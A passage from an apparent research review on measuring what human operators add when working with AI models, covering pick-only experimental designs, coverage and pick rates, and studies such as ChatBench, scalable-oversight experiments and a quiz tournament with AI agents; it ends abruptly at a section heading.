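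In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) distinguished producing answers from choosing among them in teams of three models. Each team discussed a problem under up to ten sets of roles and rules, and one member then picked from the resulting pool of candidate answers. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the pool contained a correct answer for 75.2% of problems, and the team scored 66.7%. On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, the pool contained a correct answer for 87.9% of problems, but the team scored only 72.8%.

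The difference seems to depend on how easy it is to recognise correct reasoning. Pappu and colleagues showed ten outside models one correct and one wrong solution from the same team and recorded how often they chose the correct one. Teams tended to gain more over their strongest member on benchmarks where the outside models chose correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation covers only eight benchmarks and doesn't prove a cause, but it fits the finding that public examples make picking nearly perfect in programming.

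The mathematics and physics team also beat the 59.0% scored by an oracle that chose among the members' separate answers. This is good evidence that discussion produced new answers, though the oracle had only three answers to choose from and the team had a larger pool. One model playing all the roles scored 58.7% at about the same total cost, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the team's lead.

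### Beating the human and beating both

A team can do better than its human member and still do worse than its model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it human augmentation when the team beats the human alone, and human-AI synergy when the team beats both the human and the AI working alone. The paper combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

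Teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. They beat the better one by 0.46 when it was the human and trailed it by 0.54 when it was the AI. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was not significantly different from zero.

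Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whoever is better at the task is also better at knowing which answer to trust. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human had the final decision. One set of experiments, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, illustrates the idea:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
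| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Synergy is a useful test of whether a team is worth having, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning the team adds. Even the bird result doesn't require any reasoning beyond what each side had at the start. If the human and the AI made independent errors, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the images, so a good chooser could reach 90% without finding any answer that both had missed. A team can also add many answers and show no synergy, as the radiologists in the knee study did.

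Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Better models have not closed this gap so far, though the analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind current models. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the papers from the 2024 review and found somewhat higher synergy where participants learned whether their answers had been right, though it calls this result tentative.

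*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made the three-way comparison on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark for language models. For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 people online. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. About half of the participants answered each of those nine questions on their own before consulting the chatbot. The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times by itself.

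With GPT-4o, the teams scored between the human alone and the model alone in four of the five subjects. In high-school mathematics, for example, people scored 41% alone and at least 70% with GPT-4o, which scored 85% by itself. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama-3.1-8b shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9 when people used them. People who answered before seeing the chatbot's advice corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

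Chang and colleagues found more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times by itself. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out information or asked a different question. This suggests that these teams lost most of their points through low coverage in the conversation, rather than because users rejected good answers.

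The opposite also happened on some questions, where a model was right in fewer than 10% of its solo attempts but the user submitted the correct answer. In about half of these cases with GPT-4o, the correct answer had appeared in the conversation. The user's wording may have helped the model find it, or the model may have produced it by chance. By the pass@*k* formula, a model that is right 4 times in 50 has a 29% chance of producing a correct answer in four attempts. Without the matched comparison, some of these chance successes would count as the user's contribution.

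### Combining answers without a conversation

When a human and a model answer separately and a formula combines their answers, discussion can't explain the result. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this kind of combination on BrainBench, a benchmark for predicting neuroscience results. Each item shows two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered findings, and asks which is real. The data came from 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, an older family of language models.

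The method is a logistic regression, which learns from past items how much weight to give each member. Each member votes for one of the two abstracts, and the vote counts in proportion to that member's confidence. The experts reported their confidence on a slider. For the models, Yáñez and colleagues used the difference between the two abstracts in perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model.

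The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every combination of one, two or three models. This was possible because humans and models were both more often right when they were more confident, and because they tended to find different items difficult. When Yáñez and colleagues removed the confidence ratings and kept only the votes, adding a human no longer reliably helped. In a second test, on distorted photographs, the combination worked equally well without the confidence ratings.

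They chose items and models for which the gap between humans and machines was fairly small, and they expect the benefit to shrink as the models' lead grows. The method is still a useful baseline for current teams, because it needs only the operator's pre-advice answer, the model's answer and two confidence ratings. If operators who talk to the model score no higher than this formula, the conversation has not raised the score beyond what the separate answers could have supplied.

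## Pick-only conditions and how well people choose

An operator who talks to a model can choose among its answers, ask for more, or write one unaided. To measure how well operators choose, researchers have to remove the other two options. In a pick-only condition, the operator must submit one of a fixed set of candidates. If none of them is correct, the operator can't get the item right, so the addition rate is zero and the score equals coverage times the pick rate.

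### Setting up the condition

A researcher can run a pick-only condition in six steps:

1. Generate and freeze the candidates, and give the same set to every operator and any automatic picker in the comparison.
2. Merge candidates that give the same answer. Otherwise, an operator who sees one answer three times out of four can side with the majority, which software does for free. The researcher keeps the counts, because a majority vote needs them.
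3. Put the candidates in a new random order for each operator.
4. Hide the models' names, their confidence and any ranking of the candidates.
5. Let the operator select one candidate. There is no text box, no chat window and no second language model, which would supply new candidates. Web search and calculators can stay if the other arms of the experiment have them too.
6. Log the time from when the item appears to when the operator submits a choice.

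The order matters because people favour what they see first. Xu and colleagues showed people two suggestions per item and found cases where the second was right but people seemed to have settled on the first. Their version of GPQA also listed the correct answer first on every question, so an operator who noticed this could have got full marks without reading the questions.

Clicks are also easier to process than typed answers, which can bias a comparison between arms. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues found that their software had dropped 25.8% of the answers from unassisted people because the format was slightly off, but only 0.08% from an assisted arm whose interface constrained the format. This error accounted for most of the assisted arm's apparent advantage until they fixed it.

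Researchers can show the operator the answers alone or with the model's rationale for each. A rationale gives the operator something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

A pick-only condition can also include a "none of these" button. Choosing it never earns a point, because it doesn't answer the question. But it is the correct choice on uncovered items, where no candidate is right, so its use on those items shows how often people notice that the model has failed. In free collaboration, operators often have to notice this before they try to add an answer of their own. Without the button, operators who distrust every candidate have to guess, and some of their guesses will raise the pick rate.

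### The chance floor

If an item has *k* distinct candidates and one is correct, a random click is right with probability 1/*k*. With three candidates, picking correctly 40% of the time is barely better than chance. A "none of these" button lowers the chance rate to 1/(*k* + 1). If *j* candidates are correct and there is no such button, the chance rate is *j*/*k*.

Merging duplicates makes *k* vary between items. Suppose all four attempts agree on 50 of the 140 covered items in the invented benchmark, leaving only one candidate to click. Another 60 items have two distinct candidates, 20 have three and 10 have four. Each item has one correct candidate. Random clicking would get the first 50 right, plus about 39 of the other 90. Operators who get 124 of the 140 right have a pick rate of 89%, but they had no choice on 50 of the 140. On the other 90, they get 74 right, which is 82% against a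 random-clicking floor of 44%.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses a measure like conversion efficiency, with random choice in place of the majority vote. For the figures here, that measure is (74 − 39)/(90 − 39), or about 69%. In the paper's test, a language model scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated moderately with the reference labels (0.47), yet picking the highest-scoring answer closed only 21% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection. One reason was that the model rated each answer separately and often gave several the same score. In a test with two answers per prompt, comparing them directly raised the share of the gap closed from 21.1% to 61.2%. People may not share this weakness, but the result is a good reason to show them the candidates side by side.

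### Three candidates with rationales

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Most items concerned questions that matter for overseeing AI, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each item in each condition, and the most common answer became the committee's answer. Unassisted committees scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%, while an oracle that chose between their answers would have scored 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with a second model helped less than pairing it with people. On the test items, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash reached 74.9%, while one choosing between a human committee and either model reached at least 78.1%.

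In one assisted condition, people saw up to three candidates from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues merged duplicates, shuffled the order and hid Sonnet's confidence, which is close to the procedure above. But the condition may not have been strictly pick-only. They write that the rater "selects the final answer" but also report a result "among responses selecting a listed candidate", which implies that some people answered in another way. For most datasets, the instructions did not say whether people could search the web.

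Seeing the candidates barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it changed which items they got right. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, to about 84%, where Sonnet's own benchmark answer was right, and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where it was wrong. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the assisted committees would therefore score only about 72%, so showing people the candidates removed almost half of what their answers could have added to Sonnet's.

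Some of the loss came from poor picking. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose a listed candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Liar's Bench asks whether a message is deceptive, and Attune asks which of two replies a user preferred, so random guessing would be right half the time on both.

People did so much worse than chance partly because of the items themselves, since what misleads a model often misleads people too. On the test items that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted committees were right only about 28% of the time on Liar's Bench and 36% on Attune. The rationales probably account for some of the rest. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people correctly called this deceptive.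 Sonnet assigned 95% to "not deceptive". Its rationale for that answer flatly stated that the message was truthful, while its rationale for the other answer began "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw these rationales chose "not deceptive". The interface hid the 95%, but the wording may have revealed Sonnet's confidence.

Asking a model for its three most likely answers, as Shi and colleagues did, risks this problem because the model has to argue for its first choice and two less likely answers in the same response. A researcher could instead sample separate attempts and show each answer with the reasoning that led to it, although the attempts might not include the right answer.

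By contrast, on FACTS, a set of factual questions that usually require a web search, committee accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidates. Sonnet had no search tool when it wrote them, so many items probably had no correct candidate. If so, the drop would reflect missing correct answers more than poor picking.

Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between conditions as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Within each dataset, different people took part in each condition, sometimes very few. Eleven people gave all the unassisted answers about the household robot, and 21 gave the answers with candidates. Differences between these groups may therefore explain some of the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%. There was a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a second kind of assistance, in which Gemini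 split each item into subtasks, but that comparison has the same weakness.

Shi and colleagues also tested routers, which are programs that submit either the human's or the model's answer for each item, usually based on how confident each side is. For each of 260 configurations, they took the router that did best on the test items. Even with this hindsight, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

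Confidence was too weak a guide for choosing between answers. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement among the human raters was less informative, at 64%. Some routers therefore almost never used the human answers. One used them on only 54 of 3,163 items, and so made 15 of the 418 corrections to Gemini's answers that the committees could have supplied.

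### Two candidates on the hardest items

Xu and colleagues showed participants two candidates instead of three, and only on the 191 items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Their experiment was further from pick-only because the 46 participants gave their own answers after seeing the two suggestions. They could also search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. On 18 items, the participants' majority answer was right even though neither suggestion was, which could not happen in a strict pick-only arm.

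The suggestions raised people's accuracy by about 10 points, to just above the model's own. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when GPT-5-mini's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, and those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time. Adopted suggestions were sometimes right in these cases, presumably because one of the two could be right even when the model's usual answer was not.

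By these figures, on the items that the model got wrong, adopted suggestions contributed roughly 13 points to the score (0.61 × 22.0%) and other answers contributed about 11 (0.39 × 28.9%). Nearly half of the correct answers on these items therefore came from outside the two suggestions. Some may have come from another AI tool rather than the participant's own reasoning.

Participants also missed correct suggestions. When at least one suggestion was right, the majority adopted it on 24 items that unassisted people had got wrong, but failed to adopt it on 20 others. Xu and colleagues think the effort of checking explains much of this. Suggestions helped when they gave people something to look for in a long text. They did harm on tedious tasks, such as evaluating deeply nested true-or-false expressions, where people seemed to accept wrong suggestions to avoid the work.

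Combining human and model answers barely helped here either. On the full test set of 952 items, the best router scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from no gain. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the routers used the model's answer at least 93% of the time.

### Freedom to leave the set

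Neither experiment compared people who had to pick one of the candidates with people who could also give an answer outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) made this comparison with an image classifier instead of a language model. Its 2,751 participants sorted photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers in total. The classifier was right on 84.8% of the photographs, and people without help on 76.0%.

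Participants saw a prediction set, a short list of plausible labels from the classifier, instead of a single label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built the sets by conformal prediction, which scores every label, then uses photographs with known answers to find a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that the set will contain the right label with a probability, called coverage, that the researcher sets in advance, say 95%.

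Higher coverage requires larger sets. Except on the easiest photographs, people were more accurate with smaller sets that still contained the right label. Raising coverage from 90% to 98%, for example, would lower the score if it cut the pick rate from 92% to 82%, since 0.90 × 0.92 is about 83% and 0.98 × 0.82 is about 80%. Adding candidates can therefore lower a human picker's score, even though it can only help an oracle.

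In the strict version of the experiment, participants had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any remaining label. The strict version led to higher accuracy at every competitive setting of the cut-off. In the lenient version, participants found fewer correct labels outside the set than they missed inside it.

The result may not carry over to language models. The classifier was almost 9 points more accurate than the participants, who were not specialists, and an expert working with a weak model might gain from the same freedom. A later study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), applies the same idea to tasks that require a series of decisions. It reports that limiting people to a set of actions may let them outperform both the AI and people working alone.

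Free collaboration can change how people pick, which matters for benchmark studies. Suppose operators in a pick-only arm of the invented benchmark get 124 of the 140 covered items right. In free collaboration, they get 116 of those right and add 16 correct answers on the uncovered items. Their score rises by only 8, from 124 to 132, because they lost 8 correct picks. Subtracting the pick-only score from the free score therefore gives the additions minus the lost picks, which can be negative, as it was with the photographs.

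### Whether displayed reasoning helps

If rationales can mislead people, how a model presents its reasoning may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. They planted a single error in some solutions and asked people to find it. A false alarm means reporting an error in a correct solution.

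| Format | False alarms | Planted errors located | Preferred overall by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts, with agreement score | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Ordered subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Reusable template | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

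Plain steps did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. More people chose ordered subproblems than any other format as the best for critical evaluation, but that format produced the most false alarms. Asking operators which display they find helpful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

The false-alarm figures are imprecise because each person judged each format only once in this task, and the best and worst formats differ by only a handful of answers. On one of the three benchmarks, Lim and colleagues could plant errors in only two of the formats, so the location figures are also hard to compare. People judged the solutions one at a time. Choosing between a right and a wrong solution could be easier, because the operator can look at where the two diverge.

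Evidence may help an operator more than argument. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. A pick-only condition has to show the verdicts, because people choose among them, but it could show each candidate with its sources instead of an argument for it.

### Candidates without the question

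An operator may pick the right candidate for reasons unrelated to the question. Correct answers might be longer, more precise, or less odd than the others. To test for this, researchers can give a separate group of operators the candidates without the question. If this group scores well above chance, the candidates themselves contain clues.

Researchers already use this control on language models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks and withheld the questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions.

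Some of this success came from shallow clues. One question asked which of four items could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. This strategy no longer worked when Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove.

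Often, though, the models worked out the missing question. Among the science items where a model's written reasoning included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. People can also infer a missing question. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), people who saw a text without the question it answered picked the right question from three options 60% of the time, where chance is 33%. A language model was right 76% of the time.

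A high score without the question suggests that the candidate answers contain surface clues, but it doesn't prove that operators who see the question rely on them. Suppose operators pick correctly 80% of the time with the question and 55% without it, and chance is 33%. Operators who see only the candidates score 22 points above chance, but those who can also read the question may not use the clues at all. Researchers should look at the items that people got right without the question and rewrite or drop those with an obvious giveaway.

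The control works best when the operator sees answers without rationales. A rationale usually restates the question, or enough of it for the operator to reconstruct it, so researchers who show rationales in the main experiment have to remove them from the control.

### Picking still takes reasoning

A pick-only condition may not isolate picking, because operators may solve the item themselves and then click the candidate that matches. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes several ways to use a prediction set, including checking a judgement already made and narrowing down the options. An operator can do either in a pick-only condition, and the recorded click is the same.

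In a pick-only condition, operators can reason however they like, but they can submit only an answer that the model has already produced. The score therefore measures how much a person can get out of the model's existing answers. It doesn't measure how much of the thinking the person did, so a high pick-only score is no evidence that people contribute little.

The restriction is still informative because it keeps some reasoning from affecting the score. An operator who correctly solves an uncovered item gets no credit in a pick-only arm but a full point in free collaboration. On covered items, an operator who solves the problem correctly scores the same as one who guesses the right answer.

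Researchers who want to know how often operators solve the item before seeing advice can ask some of them to answer it first. They should do this in a separate arm, because committing to an answer may change how people choose. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a pre-advice answer to preserve people's corrections of the model. That possible effect is a good reason to test the step, but also a reason to leave it out of the standard condition.

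## What operators add when they may write their own answers

Researchers can measure the answers that a pick-only condition rules out by showing operators the same frozen candidates and adding a text box. The operator may then submit a candidate or write a different answer, but still can't prompt the model.

The text box shows which answers operators added, but not when they thought of them. For that, researchers need both the pre-advice answer and the final answer to each item. Comparing both with the candidates gives four outcomes:

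| Final answer | Matches a candidate? | If correct, counts as | Who had it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from before | Yes | Picked | Operator and model, separately |
| Kept from before | No | Added | Operator alone |
| Switched to a candidate | Yes | Picked | Model alone |
| New | No | Added | Neither |

In case B of the invented benchmark, the operators got 28 of the 60 uncovered items right. Suppose they had 22 of those answers before they saw the candidates. An oracle choosing between pre-advice answers and candidates would also have got those 22, but not the 6 new ones. The records also show losses. The operators may have started with 27 correct answers on these items and replaced 5 of them with wrong candidates.

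Operators may come up with a new answer without any help from the candidates, because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look. A control group could answer twice without seeing any candidates in between. If that group found 4 new correct answers on the same 60 items, the candidates would explain only about 2 of the operators' 6.

Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People seldom switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own, even when the AI was right. Independent people asked to break the tie tended to side with the AI when it was correct. Having operators answer before they see the AI's advice could therefore protect their additions but lower the pick rate.

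### A quiz tournament with both records

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) kept both records in two quiz tournaments. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team drafted two AI agents at a time from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI but for different reasons, so the tournaments were unusually favourable to teamwork.

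In the bonus rounds, the players conferred and gave an answer that didn't count. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and submitted a final answer, which could be their own, an agent's or a new one. (In another part of the game, agents could answer without human approval unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the agents on.) The 24 games produced 1,440 decisions in the bonus rounds:

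| Who was right | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Players, before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one agent (coverage) | 77.6% |
| Players or at least one agent | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams scored 0.5 points higher than an oracle that chose among the three starting answers, so they must have found at least about 7 answers that neither side had at the start.

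Gor and colleagues write that teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither side was initially right, but they give no count. Neither side was initially right in 18.8% of the 1,440 decisions, or about 271. The teams found about 15 new correct answers if the 5.5% is a share of those 271 decisions, or about 79 if it is a share of all 1,440.

Neither reading fits the other figures well. Teams kept 98.0% of their correct pre-advice answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which suggests they lost about 43 correct answers that one side had at the start. To finish 7 ahead, they needed about 50 new correct answers, far more than 15. But only 7.7% of final answers, about 111, differed from both agents' answers. Roughly 45 of those were probably correct pre-advice answers that players kept when both agents were wrong, so at most 66 were new. The best estimate is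 therefore 50 to 66, or about a fifth of the 271.

On that estimate, the teams had a pick rate of about 96% and an addition rate of about 30%. They scored 22 points more than a randomly chosen agent, with about 15 of those points from picking and about 7 from added answers.

Some of the 50 to 66 may not be new. A player may have had the right answer but failed to persuade the team in the first discussion. An agent's explanation could also contain the right answer even though the agent submitted a different one. Gor and colleagues marked the agents' answers with software but had human judges check the teams' answers. If the software rejected a correct answer because of its wording, a team that copied it would seem to have found a new answer.

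### How the teams chose

One of the researchers, with experience of such tournaments, watched the recordings and noted why teams changed their answers. The analysis covers 682 changes in which the available answers conflicted and at least one was right. In 55% of these, the two agents agreed and the team adopted their answer. The table shows what teams relied on in the other 307.

| Basis for the choice | Share of the 307 | Final answer correct |
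|---|---|---|
| Players' own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear basis | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 3.6% | 54.5% |

The players' own knowledge therefore decided about 34% of all 682 changes, not 75%. The 90.9% is also closer to a pick rate than to overall accuracy, because the analysis leaves out every case where no available answer was right. Teams were right every time they followed two agreeing agents, but this means little because the same exclusion removes cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer and the players had also started out wrong. The bottom two rows cover only 13 and 11 decisions.

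Still, the players apparently picked well because they knew the subject. They could often recognise a right answer they had not produced themselves, and the split counts all of that knowledge as picking. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped most. These explanations were more often correct, and players were more likely to trust them.

Agreement from an agent could also mislead the players. In 31 cases, one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%). Those 20 were about half of all the cases in which teams kept a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion.

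The figures differ slightly in the conference proceedings, where Gor and colleagues report that at least one side was right at the start in 80.5% of decisions and that the final answer was right in 81.4%. They give the players' own knowledge as the basis for 35.0% of all choices, with 92.4% accuracy, while the appendix has 75% and 81%. The preprint's counts are also inconsistent, with 998 decisions listed as having a wrong pre-advice answer and 666 a right one, for a total of 1,664 instead of 1,440. The estimates above are therefore approximate, but the teams slightly outperformed the oracle in both versions.

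### Knowledge that the model lacked

An earlier experiment found human-AI teams that did better than either the person or the model alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can supervise a model that is better than they are at a task. Participants chatted with a model about exam questions from MMLU and short stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The stories were about 5,000 words long, too long to read in full in the five minutes participants had.

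| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These gains of about 10 points over the model come from only 100 questions per condition and four people per benchmark. Bowman and colleagues started with five in each group but left out one who scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but the exclusion also shows how much a result can depend on who the operators are. Because people talked to a live model, the scores also don't show how many of the correct answers the model would have given anyway.

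Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest a simple explanation for much of the MMLU gain: people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose people know a share *s* of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their solo score is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/4, and setting this to 57.2% gives an *s* of about 43%. If they defer to a model with accuracy *m* on everything else, the team scores

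*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

Bowman and colleagues' model also scored 57.2% when asked directly, so the formula predicts a team score of 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. But the calculation shows that a team could gain this much without anyone spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning.

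The team's lead over the model in this calculation is *s*(1 − *m*), which shrinks as the model improves. The lead is 18 points when the model scores 57.2% and about 4 points when it scores 90%. In practice it would probably shrink faster, because a better model is likely to learn many of the facts that people could have supplied. Recchia and colleagues draw the same conclusion about knowledge that people have and models lack in the longer version of their paper. With frozen candidates, these answers would correctly count as added, but they don't show that people can evaluate a model on questions they can't answer themselves.

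The evidence that Bowman and colleagues' participants used this strategy is indirect. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 399 MMLU conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This is consistent with people skipping the chat when they knew the answer, but harder questions may instead have led to longer conversations.

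No such pattern appeared on QuALITY, where people could rarely know the answer without reading the story. Participants asked the model for quotations, then searched the text to check them. This looks more like collaboration, since the model found the relevant passage and the person judged what it meant.

### Two tests on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions that most participants probably could not answer alone. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two options.

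In one experiment, 192 people answered each of four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model scored 75% when asked directly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options, and they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped when the model's direct answer was wrong.

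By design, the model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 in total. People got 72 of those right, which is 37.5% and worse than tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The person found contradictions, combined several of the model's replies, or both | 40 |
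| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person apparently gave the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The person already knew the answer | 1 |
| The person used an outside source | 1 |

A researcher who counted the model's direct answer as the only candidate would credit the operators with 72 additions. In 20 of these, the model had given the right answer in the chat, so the operator may only have accepted it. The 40 conversations in the second row are better evidence of a human contribution, but the operator still had only two options, and a contradiction in the model's answers could be enough to make someone choose the other option.

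The other experiment was closer to the design with frozen candidates. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers recorded how likely they thought each option was, read a fixed answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

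Neither group beat the model. Those with the research questions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many were reassured that they had found nothing to contradict the model. GPT-4's research questions may not have helped because, on the items it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

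Ten other people did the same task with web search and no AI, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer. The model's answer may have held back people who would have done better without it. But the no-AI group was very small, and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people at random.

### How much a choice can convey

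Picking and writing can also be compared by how much information each conveys, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *k* candidates conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, so clicking one of four conveys at most two. Predictable choices convey less. An operator who takes the first of four candidates 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three, conveys about 0.63 bits per item.

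A written answer, or a hint typed to a live model, can convey far more information than a click. A string of 50 letters and spaces could in principle carry 50 × log₂ 27, or about 238 bits, though real sentences carry much less because they are partly predictable.

Picking among a model's answers can improve its score only up to a limit. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is at most *kp*, whether or not the attempts are independent. Doubling the number of candidates adds one bit to the choice and at most doubles this limit. When a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, even someone who always recognizes a right answer will succeed at most 4 times in 1,000 when picking from four candidates. The limit doesn't apply to an operator who can write the answer. An operator can also get around it by making repeated choices. Picking among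 four possible next steps 20 times in a row can convey up to 40 bits, enough to steer the model to an answer that it would almost never produce by itself.

The bound does show who wrote the answer. If an operator clicks on one of four 2,000-word proofs, the model supplied every step, and the operator conveyed at most two bits. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much reasoning the operator did, since a mathematician may need weeks to reach a one-bit verdict on whether a proof is correct.

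A long answer does not prove that the reasoning is new, since an operator can reword a candidate answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a written answer conveys at most two bits about which option is right. Letting operators write their own answers matters there only because they can choose an option that no candidate contained.

Researchers can judge how new an added answer is by running the model many more times on the same item. If that answer appears about once in 100 attempts, 100 independent candidates would have a 63% chance of including it, and a good picker might have found it without the operator's text. If it never appears in 10,000 attempts, a picker could not realistically have found it.

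## Prompts, retries and the choice of which attempt to submit

An operator can't affect coverage when the candidates are frozen, but in a live conversation the operator's messages change which candidates exist, so coverage depends partly on the operator. An operator who gets a right answer after the tenth message may have steered the model to it, or may only have prompted more attempts until one was right by chance.

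Suppose a model solves an item in 5% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts would include at least one right answer 40% of the time. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, one attempt with the hint is still less likely to succeed than ten without it. A right answer late in a long conversation is therefore weak evidence that the operator's hints helped. The operator also decides when to stop and which attempt to submit, which is a form of picking even without a list of candidates.

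### First Proof's first batch

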